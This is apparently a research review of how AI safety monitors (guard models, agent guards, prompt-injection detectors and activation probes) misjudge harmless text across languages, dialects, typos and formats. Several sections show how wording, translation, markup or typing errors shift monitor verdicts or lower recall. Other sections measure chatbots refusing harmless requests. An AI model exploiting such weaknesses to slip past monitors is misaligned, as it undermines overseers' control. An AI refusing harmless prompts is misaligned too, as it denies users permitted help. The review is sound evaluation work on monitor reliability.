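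The developers say that the guard still flags some text because of its script alone, though less than before. Their results don't support a general bias against non-Latin scripts. The false positive rates for Arabic and for the group of Chinese, Japanese and Korean were within one percentage point of the English rate. The European languages had fewer false positives than English, even though most safety data is in English. The guard could still be biased against Thai script and Devanagari, the script used for Hindi, in particular. Testing it on sentences about the weather in those scripts would help settle this, because such sentences are unrelated to any forbidden topic.

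Another useful test would be to give the guard the same Hindi prompts in Devanagari and in Latin letters. The instructions for translating HaloGuard's training data required Hindi to be written in Devanagari, not Latin letters, so HaloGuard could behave very differently on the two. In the available tests, Qwen3Guard 8B raised the fewest false alarms on harmless Hindi and HaloGuard raised the most, though the tests also differed in script and task.

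### Whether thin coverage explains Hindi and Thai

HaloGuard's developers attribute the false positives in Hindi and Thai to thin coverage in the training data, but their own figures contradict this. They say Indic and Southeast Asian languages have the smallest shares of harmful examples, at 28.7 and 30.1 percent against 45.4 percent for English. The last column of the table shows even smaller shares for the European languages, for Arabic script, and for Chinese, Japanese and Korean, none of which has the same problem.

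A shortage of harmful examples is also an unlikely cause of false positives. If a smaller share of Hindi examples than of English ones is harmful, a model that uses the language as evidence should lean towards "harmless" in Hindi, so we would expect it to miss more harm rather than flag more ordinary requests.

The total amount of data doesn't explain the gap either. Indic languages average 1.3 percent of the data each and Southeast Asian languages 1.4 percent, compared with 1.3 percent for European languages, 1.4 percent for those in Arabic script, and 1.7 percent for Chinese, Japanese and Korean. The choice of translation model also doesn't explain it, since the developers used the same one for Indic languages as for Chinese, and the same one for Thai as for the European languages.

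The developers give two further reasons. They held back between 10 and 70 percent of the data from training, depending on the language, with more held back for low-resource languages. Translation models also refused to translate more of the harmful text in some languages than in others. The developers publish no figures for Hindi or Thai on either point, and the refusals would again mainly remove harmful examples.

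The guard misses more harmful text in Hindi and Thai and also flags more harmless text, which suggests it understands these languages less well. Raising the threshold alone would therefore not bring its performance up to the English level. Training coverage in a broader sense might still be the cause, if the harmless Hindi examples are too uniform or badly translated. The developers propose adding more and cleaner Indic-language examples of harmless text close to forbidden topics. Retraining the guard with only that change would test this explanation.

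Results from another project suggest that Hindi isn't inherently difficult for guard models. *IndicGuard* (2026) reports on models trained separately for each language on the same kinds of data. Their accuracy on users' prompts was 86.4 percent in English, 84.2 percent in Hindi, and between 83.6 and 85.1 percent across all ten Indic languages. Accuracy combines false positives and misses, but a guard that flagged 68.5 percent of harmless Hindi prompts, as HaloGuard did, could reach 84.2 percent accuracy only if harmless prompts made up less than a quarter of the test.

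### The same emails in four languages

The strongest evidence that changing the language can raise false positives comes from a much smaller test. In *Phishing Email Detection Using Large Language Models*, Hasan, BusiReddyGari and colleagues (2025) asked three general-purpose models whether emails were safe or phishing, meaning attempts to trick the reader into giving up passwords or money. They translated emails into Bangla, Chinese and Hindi, and after removing unusable ones had 170 safe and 9 phishing emails in each language. The table gives the number of safe emails each model labeled as phishing.

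| Model | English | Bangla | Chinese | Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 17 (10.0%) | 22 (12.9%) | 24 (14.1%) | 24 (14.1%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 4 (2.4%) | 52 (30.6%) | 29 (17.1%) | 42 (24.7%) |
| Grok-3 | 41 (24.1%) | 75 (44.1%) | 76 (44.7%) | 70 (41.2%) |

The published rates are consistent with the English results coming from the same emails, though Hasan and colleagues don't say so outright. Each English rate corresponds to a whole number of emails out of 170, and the rates for phishing fit a total of 9. If the emails match, differences in topic can't explain why Claude Sonnet 4's false positive rate rose from 2.4 percent to an average of 24.1 percent. In that case, at least 25 emails that it passed in English became false alarms in Chinese, and at least 48 did in Bangla.

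The increase depended heavily on the model. Claude Sonnet 4 had by far the fewest false alarms in English but more than GPT-4o in all three translations. A company that picked its monitor on English results alone would have chosen the wrong one for these languages. GPT-4o's increases were only five to seven emails and could partly be noise.

The test can't show whether the models became worse at recognising phishing or just more suspicious. Claude Sonnet 4 caught 8 of the 9 phishing emails in English and all 9 in every other language. This would be consistent with the model giving every email a higher score in those languages, but nine emails are too few to measure recall.

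The translations themselves may have set off some of the alarms. One of the study's prompts lists "grammatical or stylistic irregularities" among the signs of phishing, and another includes grammatical errors. Hasan and colleagues don't say which prompt they used for the multilingual test. If it was either of these, a clumsy translation would have counted as evidence of phishing even when it kept the meaning, and results on well-written Bangla emails might have been much better.

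All three models date from 2024 or 2025, and their developers have since released newer ones, so the rates are not estimates for any current model. The rates do show that a model could have an excellent false positive rate in English and a poor one in Bangla.

### Translated and native text

Translated test sets are common because using the same prompts and labels in every language makes comparison easy, and nobody has to write new prompts. Manohararajah and Thangarasa (2026), in *The Most Efficient Single-Chip Processor for the Next Token*, compared six guard models in English and five other languages, using mainly translated or adapted English prompts for the non-English tests. They measured false positives on harmless prompts only in English. For the other languages they reported F1, which doesn't separate false positives from misses.

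Lucas, Irikefe and colleagues (2026) reviewed 207 safety studies in *Breaking the Dual Curse of Multilingual AI Requires Socio-Technical Guardrails* and found that 189 used only or mostly English.

A translated test measures how a monitor handles translations, which differ from what people write themselves. The HaloGuard paper reports that language models tend to translate everything into clean, formal, standard prose, turning terse requests into polished sentences and removing slang. For example, "dad forgot email password, how get back in" and its standard English version might both become the same full, correct German sentence. A test made this way would contain none of the hurried or casual German that a monitor is most likely to misread.

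Translated tests are particularly unsuitable for measuring the effects of style. Translation can make measured false positive rates too low by removing dialect, slang and typing errors, or too high by adding awkward phrases that no native speaker would write. HaloGuard's developers tried to limit the problem by having the translation model identify each text's tone and formality, then preserve them.

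Translation can also soften harmful text. *CREST* (2025), a project to build a guard for many languages, instructed translators not to clean up the text so much that it seemed less harmful. Lucas, Irikefe and colleagues add that translation can erase signs of harm that depend on local context. A guard may be right to pass a softened text, but the test will count it as a miss.

Writing new tests in each language avoids these problems but makes comparison harder. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Zhang, Patel and colleagues, 2026) points out that native speakers wrote only a fraction of the prompts in LinguaSafe, a multilingual safety test, and that those prompts have no matching versions in other languages. Comparison was also difficult in the Ukrainian test described earlier, because the harmless texts originally written in Ukrainian were harder cases than the translated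 ones. Multilingual HateCheck is a compromise in which native speakers of each language write their own examples of the same kinds of harmless and hateful messages.

The best test suite would probably combine translated requests with ordinary messages written by native speakers. Translating the same requests can isolate the effect of changing the language, as in Demirkiran and Ernstberger's tests of agent guards. The native speakers' messages can show how many false alarms those speakers would face.

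### Mistranslations and wrong labels

A translated prompt usually keeps the label of the English original. If the translation accidentally turns a harmless prompt into a harmful one, a correct flag counts as a false positive. The measured false positive rate is then

(1 − e) × f + e × g

where e is the share of harmless prompts that the translation has spoiled, f is the false positive rate on the others, and g is the share of spoiled prompts that the monitor flags. If a monitor flags 5 percent of properly translated harmless prompts and 90 percent of spoiled ones, spoiling 2 percent of the prompts raises the measured rate from 5 to 6.7 percent.

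Errors like this could easily produce a small difference between languages, but they can't plausibly explain HaloGuard's result in Hindi. If its true rate in Hindi were 22.1 percent, as in English, translation would need to have spoiled about 60 percent of the harmless prompts, even if HaloGuard flagged every spoiled one. People had checked the translations, so an error rate that high is very unlikely.

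Zhang and colleagues also found that translation quality usually matters little. They tested how often 61 chatbot configurations refused harmful requests in ten languages, and used a statistical model to separate the safety of each chatbot, the difficulty of each request and the overall effect of each language. Translation quality explained only about 1 percent of the remaining variation between requests in different languages, but a few severe mistranslations produced extreme results. The study measured chatbots' refusals, not guard models' false positives, so the 1 percent figure may not apply to guard models. Severe mistranslations can probably still distort guard model tests, especially small ones.

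Checking translations automatically is difficult in the languages where errors are most likely. *CultureGuard* (2025), which describes a multilingual guard, translated each text back into English and compared its safety label with that of the original. This can catch a change in meaning, but it may miss awkward wording that translating back removes. The HaloGuard team used a language model to check whether translations of harmful text kept their intent. In a trial with Amharic, the model rejected 29 of 30 translations that other checks, including a manual review, had found accurate. The team turned the check off for several African languages.

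Labels can be wrong even in the original language. HaloGuard's developers reviewed 1,420 cases in which their guard disagreed with the labels of English benchmarks. They judged 77 percent of the apparent misses to be harmless prompts mislabeled as harmful, such as a request for a joke about men, but only 3 percent of the apparent false positives to be harmful. Correcting the labels cut the 0.8B version's miss rate from 9.5 to 3.1 percent, but its false positive rate only from 4.3 to 3.2 percent.

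The developers judged these cases by their own safety policy and reviewed only those where the guard disagreed with the label, so they missed any cases where both were wrong. The true miss rate is therefore probably higher than the reported one. Their finding on false positives is more credible, because it reflects badly on their own product.

Native speakers can also disagree about what is harmful. In French, the annotators who checked Multilingual HateCheck labelled 55 percent of the harmless contrast cases hateful. Qwen3Guard 8B flagged 30.3 percent of the French cases, and some of those flags would look correct to many French speakers. The English suite includes only cases where most annotators agreed with the intended label. Differences between English and French false positive rates therefore partly reflect how carefully each suite's makers removed disputed cases.

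*Lost in Refusal* (Nikkumbh, Kang and Pham, 2026) used the 4B version of Qwen3Guard to judge a small multilingual model's answers to about 250 harmless prompts per language. The guard flagged 1.6 percent of the answers in English, 4.8 percent in Chinese, 5.6 percent in Korean and 10.4 percent in Swahili. Some of these flags may be correct, because a harmless question can receive a bad answer and the small model may have written worse answers in Swahili. The apparent rise in flags as training data gets scarcer may therefore not be entirely a rise in false positives. The guard's verdicts in Swahili also agreed too rarely with the researchers' own labels to meet their standard, and those labels were based on translations into English.

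Their results in Korean are more reliable. After they trained the small model further on harmless instructions, the guard flagged 17.9 percent of its Korean answers to harmful prompts, up from 5.2 percent. Three native speakers from outside the team read answers without knowing which version of the model had written them. All three found more unsafe answers after the training, but the increases they found were only about 40 to 75 percent as large as the guard's. The share of Korean answers to harmless prompts that the guard flagged also rose, by 5.5 percentage points. Some of the guard's additional flags were probably due to how the retrained model wrote, which would be an effect of style within a single language.

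The readers also disagreed about the same 150 answers from the original model. One marked 26 as unsafe and another marked 12. A difference of a few percentage points between two languages could therefore come entirely from who labelled the answers.

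## Experiments that change only how a request is worded

Rewording a message while keeping its content fixed is the strongest test of whether style itself causes false positives, because both versions have the same topic, author and correct label. The results are weaker evidence about real users, since a terse note generated by a language model, for example, may not resemble what a hurried person types.

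### Changed verdicts and random noise

Suppose a monitor judges n harmless messages in their original wording and again after rewriting. Let b be the number it flags only after rewriting, and c the number it flags only in the original wording.

change in false positive rate = (b − c) / n

flip rate = (b + c) / n

If n is 1,000, b is 60 and c is 20, the false positive rate rises by 4 percentage points and the flip rate is 8 percent. If b and c are both 40, the flip rate is still 8 percent but the false positive rate doesn't change.

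Some verdicts also change at random. According to *SITO*, the commercial service in the Ukrainian test gave inconsistent decisions on 3.2 percent of 2,332 cases across three identical runs. The same test included 238 pairs of English texts and Ukrainian translations. The service judged only one version correctly in 11 pairs (4.6 percent), and in 7 of those it was the Ukrainian version. This random variation could explain most or all of these differences.

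Demirkiran and Ernstberger measured this noise in agent guards with a placebo that changes only the spaces in a request. One model, gpt-oss-120b, changed 12.7 percent of its verdicts under the placebo and 12.9 percent when the request was terse. Subtracting the placebo rate leaves an effect of 0.2 percentage points for terse wording, which without the placebo would have seemed to change one verdict in eight.

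### The design of LinguaGuardBench

The test set, LinguaGuardBench, contains 1,220 steps from recorded runs of AI agents doing banking, messaging, travel and office tasks. In each step the agent proposes a tool call. Of these calls, 868 are labeled safe and 352 unsafe. Many steps share an instruction, so there are only 58 different instructions.

Each instruction has 12 new versions: the placebo, six English rewordings, and translations into German, French, Turkish, Swahili and Amharic. A language model wrote the translations and four of the rewordings: one terse, one casual, one wordy and polite, and one with different vocabulary. A person wrote the fifth, and a program made the sixth by adding typos to 8 percent of eligible words. Names, dates, amounts and quoted text stayed the same, and no version could add urgency or permission. Two language models checked that the task was the same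 in every version. A person also read all the versions except those in Swahili and Amharic, which nobody on the team could read.

The history, the proposed call and the label stayed the same, so only the new wording or noise could change a verdict. The 19 guards ranged from small open models to leading commercial ones. Four of them (TS-Guard, ShieldAgent, Safiron and AgentDoG) were trained specifically to judge agents.

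### Translated requests

The table gives each guard's false positive rate on the original English requests and the change, in percentage points, after translation.

| Guard | English rate | German | French | Turkish | Swahili | Amharic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1.2% | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 7.2% | −0.1 | −0.3 | +0.5 | not tested | not tested |
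| Nemotron 3.5 30B | 33.8% | +4.7 | +0.1 | +4.1 | −0.8 | +5.0 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 35.0% | −1.0 | −0.6 | −0.9 | −0.6 | +0.2 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 30.3% | +0.3 | +0.2 | +2.0 | +0.8 | +2.8 |
| Nemotron Nano 9B | 17.2% | −0.7 | −1.2 | −0.6 | −1.0 | −1.4 |
| TS-Guard 7.6B | 7.1% | +3.6 | +1.0 | +2.8 | −2.2 | +1.8 |
| ShieldAgent 7B | 43.8% | −7.6 | −5.4 | −3.8 | −5.3 | −3.8 |

The largest increase was 5.0 points, for Nemotron 3.5 30B in Amharic. The guard already blocked a third of the 868 safe steps in English, and it blocked about 43 more in Amharic. TS-Guard's increase in German was smaller in points but larger in proportion, with 50% more false alarms than in English.

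Open guards with 12 to 30 billion parameters mostly blocked more safe steps after translation, and none lost recall. All the significant losses of recall were in guards with fewer than 10 billion parameters. The largest was in Nemotron Nano 9B, whose recall fell from 54.0 to 46.6 percent in Amharic. That guard's false positive rate also fell slightly in every language, so it seems to have become more lenient overall.

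A guard's size is only a rough guide to which error will grow. TS-Guard is small, but its main change was to block more safe steps, and Qwen 3.8 27B hardly changed. Recall also had little room to rise in some of the larger guards. Gemma 4 12B caught every unsafe step in English, so if translation raised all its scores, the only visible effect would be more false positives.

Flips became more frequent as languages became rarer. Among the nine guards below 13 billion parameters, the flip rate exceeded the placebo's by an average of 1.5 points in French, 2.1 in German, 3.1 in Turkish, 4.2 in Swahili and 4.4 in Amharic. False positives didn't follow the same order. Swahili produced about as many flips as Amharic in these guards, but across all the guards, it significantly raised false positives in some and lowered them in others. A language's rarity therefore predicted flips much better than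 it predicted false positives. Amharic was also the only language in a non-Latin script, so its results may partly reflect the script.

### Terse, casual and misspelled requests

Rewording the requests in English had much less effect. Demirkiran and Ernstberger chose the average effect of English rewording as their main measure before running the test. The table gives changes in the false positive rate in percentage points.

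| Guard | Typing mistakes | Terse | Casual | Wordy and polite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.0 | −0.2 | −0.2 | +0.5 |
| gpt-oss-120b | −4.4 | −5.6 | −3.2 | −4.0 |
| Nemotron 3.5 30B | +1.3 | −1.3 | −0.3 | −1.5 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | +0.6 | +0.1 | +1.3 | +3.0 |
| TS-Guard 7.6B | +1.0 | 0.0 | −1.2 | −2.8 |
| ShieldAgent 7B | +0.9 | −1.8 | −0.3 | −2.0 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano 4B | +1.6 | −3.1 | −0.9 | −4.8 |

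Terse wording raised any guard's false positive rate by at most 1.0 point, and typing mistakes by at most 1.6. The significant changes Demirkiran and Ernstberger list came from wordy, polite requests or from different vocabulary. Politeness reduced false positives for TS-Guard and Nemotron 3 Nano 4B but increased them for Qwen 3.5 9B on the same requests. The only significant loss of recall was 1.3 points, for gpt-oss-120b on terse requests.

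The false positive rate of gpt-oss-120b fell under all six rewordings, by 3.2 to 5.6 points. The drops were similar even though the styles were very different, which suggests that something other than style caused them, perhaps a difference between the runs. Usage limits also kept this model from completing all the planned tests.

ShieldAgent was the guard most sensitive to English wording. It changed 6.7 percent of its verdicts on terse requests, compared with 1.6 percent under the placebo. Its false positive rate still fell, because more verdicts on safe steps changed from "block" to "pass" than from "pass" to "block".

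The test also directly checks the hypothesis that distance causes false alarms. Demirkiran and Ernstberger divided the rewordings into three groups by edit distance from the original. For all but two guards, flips were about as common in the most edited group as in the least edited one. The exceptions were Gemma 4 26B, whose flip rate rose from 0.6 to 1.6 percent, and Qwen 3.5 4B, whose rate rose from 0.7 to 1.8 percent.

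These results are good news for people who write to agents in short or careless English, but they cover only mild changes. The program misspelled 8 percent of words and left every name and date intact, which makes for neater text than many people type on a phone. None of the rewordings used dialect.

### A few instructions with large effects

The average changes are small partly because translation had no effect on most steps and a large effect on a few. For an instruction asking for the highest-rated hotel in Paris, TS-Guard blocked 12 percent of the 26 steps in English and 92 percent in Turkish. That instruction accounts for nearly a fifth of the verdicts that TS-Guard changed in Turkish. For another instruction, TS-Guard blocked 92 percent of the steps in English and 33 percent in Swahili.

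These percentages include both safe and unsafe steps, so they are not false positive rates. But they show that an average increase of 2.8 points can mean no change for most Turkish speakers and a nearly unusable agent for a few. Many of the worst cases were long lists of tasks, which Demirkiran and Ernstberger suggest testing first. However, the share of steps that Nemotron 3.5 30B blocked also rose from 36 to 93 percent when a request to see unread emails was in Amharic.

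This concentration makes the study's statistics less certain than they look. Demirkiran and Ernstberger calculated their confidence intervals by resampling the 589 recorded runs, as if the runs were independent. About ten runs share each instruction, though, and therefore each translation. They acknowledge that the intervals are probably too narrow. If the effects on runs with the same instruction had a correlation of 0.2, the intervals would need to be wider by a factor of about

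√(1 + (10 − 1) × 0.2) ≈ 1.7

False positives or recall changed significantly for 39 of 77 combinations of guard and language. Chance would produce about 8 such combinations if the confidence intervals were correct, but could produce more than 30 if they were too narrow by a factor of 1.7. The translations clearly changed some verdicts on these 58 instructions, but the average effect on other instructions could be quite different. The most convincing results are the ones that appear in every language, such as ShieldAgent's lower false positive rate and Nemotron Nano 9B's lower recall.

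*SalamahBench* (2026), a safety test in standard Arabic and five dialects, handles a similar problem by keeping all six versions of a prompt together when it resamples. LinguaGuardBench could also resample whole instructions, but with only 58 of them, the confidence intervals would be wide.

### Why translation might change a verdict

Demirkiran and Ernstberger propose two mechanisms. In about 60 percent of the steps, the agent's own notes or history repeat most of the user's request in English. Translating the request into Turkish creates a mismatch with this record, which may change a guard's verdict in either direction. In the other steps, nothing in the record confirms what the user wanted, and a guard may treat a request in a foreign language as suspicious in itself, which should mainly add false alarms.

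They compared flip rates above the placebo, in percentage points, for the two kinds of step:

| Guard | Request repeated in the record | Request not repeated |
|---|---|---|
| TS-Guard 7.6B | +4.1 | +2.4 |
| Nemotron Nano 9B | +2.2 | +1.2 |
| Nemotron 3.5 30B | +1.8 | +2.8 |
| AgentDoG 4B | +2.4 | +7.2 |

The first two guards fit the mismatch explanation and the last two fit the suspicion explanation. But Demirkiran and Ernstberger had predicted that flips would concentrate on steps without a repeated request, and they proposed the two explanations only after seeing that the guards differed. Steps with a repeated request also tend to come later in a task, so they differ in other ways.

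The experiment may have created some of the mismatch. The agents originally received English requests, so their notes are in English. An agent with a real Turkish user might write its notes in Turkish and read Turkish emails. Translating the notes along with the request would test the first mechanism, because any flips that the mismatch caused should then disappear.

Gemini 3.8 Flash, the best guard in the test, avoided both problems. It gave the same verdict on all 3,660 comparisons whether or not it could see the user's request. It apparently judged each step from the rest of the record, so the language of the request couldn't affect it. This approach may not work elsewhere, because on some tasks a guard needs to know what the user asked for. For example, deleting every email in a folder is harmless if the user requested it and harmful otherwise.

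### Rewriting the text that a monitor judges

The user's request is only part of the evidence an agent guard uses. A guard model or detector often judges the rewritten text itself, so style has more opportunity to affect the result.

Pinneri and Louizos (2025), in *Guarding the Meaning*, tested six guard models that score chatbot answers. They had a small language model paraphrase each answer, first in ordinary ways and then in four unusual styles: legal jargon, Shakespearean English, melodrama and pirate talk. The table gives the share of answers originally scored as clearly safe that the guard judged unsafe in at least one paraphrase.

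| Guard model | Ordinary paraphrases | Unusual styles |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 0.25% | 6.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 0.80% | 13.3% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 8B | 0.06% | 18.9% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 2B | 0.77% | 49.4% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 0.58% | 9.7% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 0.49% | 11.5% |

This is the clearest sign in any of these experiments that unusual style can raise false alarms, since all six guards changed in the same direction. But the figures overstate the risk for a single message, because a set of paraphrases counts as changed if even one verdict in it changes. If each answer had four versions whose verdicts changed independently, a rate of 18.9 percent would mean that about 5 percent of individual verdicts changed.

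The paraphrases may also have changed the meaning. The same language model wrote and checked them. Pinneri and Louizos compared its judgements with human ratings and found that only 64 percent of the pairs it called equivalent were closely similar, though the figure rose when they required the model to be more confident. A melodramatic version of a remark about an ethnic group could be more offensive than the original, and flagging it would then be correct. The label "clearly safe" was also based on the guard's own score, and nobody had checked that each answer was harmless.

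Formatting can matter as much as wording. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) tested detectors that look for malicious instructions hidden in the documents an agent reads. One of them, PIGuard, wrongly flagged 24.6 percent of passages from README files, which describe software projects. Removing the tables, badges, links and other markup cut this to 5.6 percent. In another test, removing the field names from structured data reduced PIGuard's false positive rate from 20.0 to 6.7 percent, and it still caught about 74 percent of attacks. But when the threshold allowed only 1 percent false positives, PIGuard caught 3.0 percent of attacks in the data without field names, so the simpler format didn't make it a good detector.

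Typing mistakes can have the opposite effect on probes. David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) added about three per message in *Latent Undertow*, and the main change in one probe was that it missed harmful requests more often.

There is less direct evidence on dialect. Faisal, Rahman and Anastasopoulos (2024), in *Dialectal Toxicity Detection*, converted the same sentences into 60 language varieties, mostly by machine, and asked three language models to rate their toxicity. Accuracy on a dialect differed from accuracy on the standard variety by an average of less than 2 percentage points for two of the models and about 8 for the third. The dialects may still have changed many individual ratings, because accuracy stays the same when new errors are offset by corrections. All three models also agreed with human ratings less than half the time, so even the models with consistent accuracy across dialects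 were often wrong.

### Refusals by the chatbot itself

Some experiments measure whether a chatbot refuses a request, not whether a separate monitor flags it. Refusing a harmless request resembles a false positive, but the chatbot and the monitor may have different training data and thresholds.

Haq and Saldías (2026) report in *Dialect vs Demographics* that dialect sharply reduces refusals. They gave two chatbots, Qwen-3-VL-8B and Gemma-3-12B, about 2,200 unfinished sentences from Wikipedia on gender, race, religion and politics, and asked for a one-sentence response. Only the instruction varied. It was written in standard English, in imitations of African American English (AAE) or Singapore English (Singlish), or in standard English after a statement of the user's race or nationality. Qwen-3-VL-8B never refused, so the refusal results come only from Gemma-3-12B.

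| Instruction | Counted as refusals | Explicit refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Standard English | 4.5% | 5 of 2,201 |
| Imitation AAE | 5.4% | 3 of 2,201 |
| Imitation Singlish | 0.8% | 2 of 2,201 |
| User says he is white | 20.7% | 15 of 2,201 |
| User says he is Black | 28.9% | 7 of 2,201 |
| User says he is Singaporean | 18.8% | 6 of 2,201 |

The large reduction appears only in comparison with users who state their identity. Compared with plain standard English, the AAE instruction produced slightly more refusals, and only the Singlish instruction produced fewer. Stating an identity also changes the content of the message, so that part of the experiment doesn't test style.

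About 98 percent of the "refusals" were evasions or requests for clarification, such as asking for the full prompt. Those are natural responses to half a sentence, and the Singlish instruction may have made the task clearer. Haq and Saldías used only one instruction per dialect, so an effect of Singlish can't be separated from an effect of that instruction's wording, no matter how many Wikipedia fragments they tested it on. They also included no harmful requests, so their results can't support their conclusion that dialect weakens a model's safeguards.

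In another experiment, the format of the question affected refusals far more than dialect did. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) reports that Llama-3.1-8B refused 42 percent of AAE prompts and 39 percent of standard English ones when given them separately, but only 11 percent of both when given the two versions together.

Zhang and colleagues found that 22 of their 61 chatbot configurations were less safe in English than in low-resource languages. These were all 16 Grok configurations, all four DeepSeek configurations and two of the five Claude configurations. The 61 configurations came from only 16 models, most of them run at several settings, so the 22 are not independent cases. But a second set of prompts gave a similar result, with 22 of 53 configurations less safe in English.

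Failure to understand the other languages doesn't explain the pattern in Grok. Only 2.2 percent of its responses showed incomprehension, and correcting for them changed its rate of unsafe answers by less than one percentage point. Some of the apparent safety in other languages could still come from excessive caution. The prompts were supposed to be harmful, but a language model rated 45 of the 315 as harmless or mostly harmless. The test counts refusing even these as a safe response.

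## Stress tests of monitors that read activations or reasoning

Probes read a model's activations, while guard models and toxicity classifiers read the text itself. If activations depend more on a message's meaning than on its style, probes should raise fewer false alarms on messages written in unusual styles.

### What a linear probe learns

To train a linear probe, developers run labelled harmful and harmless messages through a language model and save the activations at one layer. Each token (a word or part of a word) has its own list of numbers there, often thousands of them. One common design, which *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* uses as a baseline, averages over the tokens:

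P(harmful) = σ(b + (1/n) × the sum of w · x)

Here x is the list of activations for one token, n is the number of tokens, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training adjusts only the weights w and the constant b, not the language model. Other probes use only the last token's activations, because by then the model has processed the whole message.

There is good reason to hope that probes respond to meaning. A language model can give the same answer to a polite question about a forgotten password and to a terse note about it, so the two sets of activations must have something in common, and a probe that relied on that would ignore the style. Models also have information about harm. When Wang and colleagues asked three models directly whether prompts were safe, the models were right about at least 96.5 percent of the prompts in each of four datasets.

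But a probe can fit its training data by using shortcuts such as sentence patterns. Wang and colleagues also trained simple classifiers that only count words and short phrases, and most of them exceeded 95 percent accuracy on the same data. A probe's 98 percent accuracy on such data is therefore little evidence that it has learned to recognise harm.

### Harmless requests in the form of harmful ones

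The replacement experiment described earlier, in which a question about making a bomb became one about making bread, tests this directly. Wang and colleagues trained each probe on harmful requests from one collection and on ordinary instructions from Alpaca or Dolly, two public datasets. The table shows the share of harmless replacements that the Alpaca-trained probes flagged, before and after GPT-4o paraphrased them.

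| Model | AdvBench: replacement | AdvBench: paraphrased | HarmBench: replacement | HarmBench: paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 75.6% | 17.3% | 75.5% | 9.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.4% | 4.0% | 79.0% | 2.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 73.6% | 0.2% | 63.5% | 0.0% |

The same kind of probe flagged 78 to 92 percent of the replacements in two other collections, MaliciousInstruct and JailbreakBench. Probes trained with Dolly did little better, flagging 63 to 87 percent across all four collections.

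It is not entirely clear what the paraphrasing changed. GPT-4o was instructed to replace harmful words with harmless ones that resemble them, for example by turning "launder money" into "lauder clothes". Some replacements must have read strangely, and paraphrasing could have removed that strangeness along with the sentence pattern. Alpaca's instructions are also largely machine-written, so a paraphrase by GPT-4o may have moved the text closer to the harmless half of the training data. Repeating the paraphrase test with Dolly, whose instructions were written by people, would help check this.

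More seriously, Wang and colleagues didn't paraphrase the harmful originals in the same way. The probes might have passed harmful paraphrases too, and then their better accuracy on the harmless ones would only mean that they pass almost anything in the new wording. The probes' results on unfamiliar datasets make this plausible. A probe on Gemma 3 27B, trained on Alpaca and a harmful collection called BeaverTailsEval, flagged 20.8 percent of Dolly's ordinary instructions and only 16.5 percent of HarmBench's harmful requests.

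### Alarming words and shared topics

Other probes detect information that word counts miss. XSTest is a test set in which harmless prompts, such as a question about how to kill a Python process, contain the same alarming words as harmful ones. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026), probes trained on XSTest reached an AUC between 0.878 and 0.931 on held-out prompts, compared with 0.728 for the best text-only classifier.

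Much of this advantage disappeared on OR-Bench, another collection with harmless prompts that sound harmful. The probes' AUC there was between 0.669 and 0.840, against 0.640 for the text classifier. The probes flagged at most 3 percent of Alpaca's instructions but between 29 and 42 percent of OR-Bench's harmless prompts. They had evidently learned to use context, but what they learned was partly specific to how XSTest's prompts were written.

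Schwarz (2026), in *The Entanglement Wall*, made the comparison harder by using 70 pairs of requests, each with a harmful request and a legitimate one on the same subject in a similar format. For example, one request might involve adapting malware for an attack and the other analysing it after one. Schwarz trained a probe on each of five language models, using AdvBench and Alpaca, and set the thresholds to catch about 95 percent of harmful requests from AdvBench.

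| Model | Harmful requests flagged | Matched harmless requests flagged | Harmless XSTest prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70 of 70 | 69 of 70 | 0 of 250 |
| Mistral 7B | 69 of 70 | 69 of 70 | 3 of 250 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 66 of 70 | 57 of 70 | 0 of 250 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 70 of 70 | 68 of 70 | 1 of 250 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 66 of 70 | 48 of 70 | 0 of 250 |

These errors come mostly from topic, so security researchers would set off constant alarms however they phrased their requests. The probes' scores did carry some information about the requested action, since the harmful request scored higher than its harmless partner in 83 to 93 percent of pairs, but no single threshold separated the two kinds of request well. Other types of probe trained on the same data flagged at most 21 percent of the matched harmless requests but caught only 20 to 67 percent of the harmful ones.

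Probes trained on the matched pairs did far better, with an AUC of at least 0.98 on held-out pairs. This shows that the activations contain the distinction, but the text contains it too, since a word-frequency classifier trained on the same pairs reached an AUC of 0.955.

False positive rates on XSTest also depend so much on a probe's design that one probe's rate is a poor guide to another's. Wang and colleagues report that their probes flagged between 40 and 80 percent of the harmless prompts, while Schwarz's flagged at most 1.2 percent. Both trained on similar public data, but Wang and colleagues used the last token at the last layer, while Schwarz combined the highest activations from across the prompt at an earlier layer and chose the threshold differently.

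Some probes do better on unfamiliar data when the model is first asked to classify the user's message. David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, added a short instruction to do this after the message and applied the probe at the end of the instruction. On datasets left out of training, the average AUC rose by 3.8 points for Llama 3.1 8B and 3.2 for Gemma 4 12B, but by only 0.6 for Qwen 3.5 9B, which had little room to improve. For Llama and Gemma, asking for a label of "A" or "B" worked about as well as asking for "malicious" or "benign", so the gain didn't depend on naming harm. David and Fomin don't claim that their probe measures harm.

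### Typing mistakes and unfamiliar formats

David and colleagues measured how ordinary typing mistakes change a model's activations. A single wrong letter rotated the activations at that token by 43 to 56 degrees on average, but the effect on later tokens shrank to less than 15 percent of its original size within about ten tokens. A probe that uses only the last token is therefore most vulnerable to mistakes at the end of a message.

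When messages had about three mistakes each, mostly near the end, such a probe's AUC barely changed, from 0.998 to 0.993, but its recall at a 1 percent false positive rate fell from 97.4 to 85.4 percent. Harmful messages tended to score lower and harmless ones higher. The average harmless score rose by only 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, but one harmless message in twenty rose by at least 0.185. David and colleagues held false positives at 1 percent, so some of the lost recall may come from setting a higher threshold to keep those harmless messages below it.

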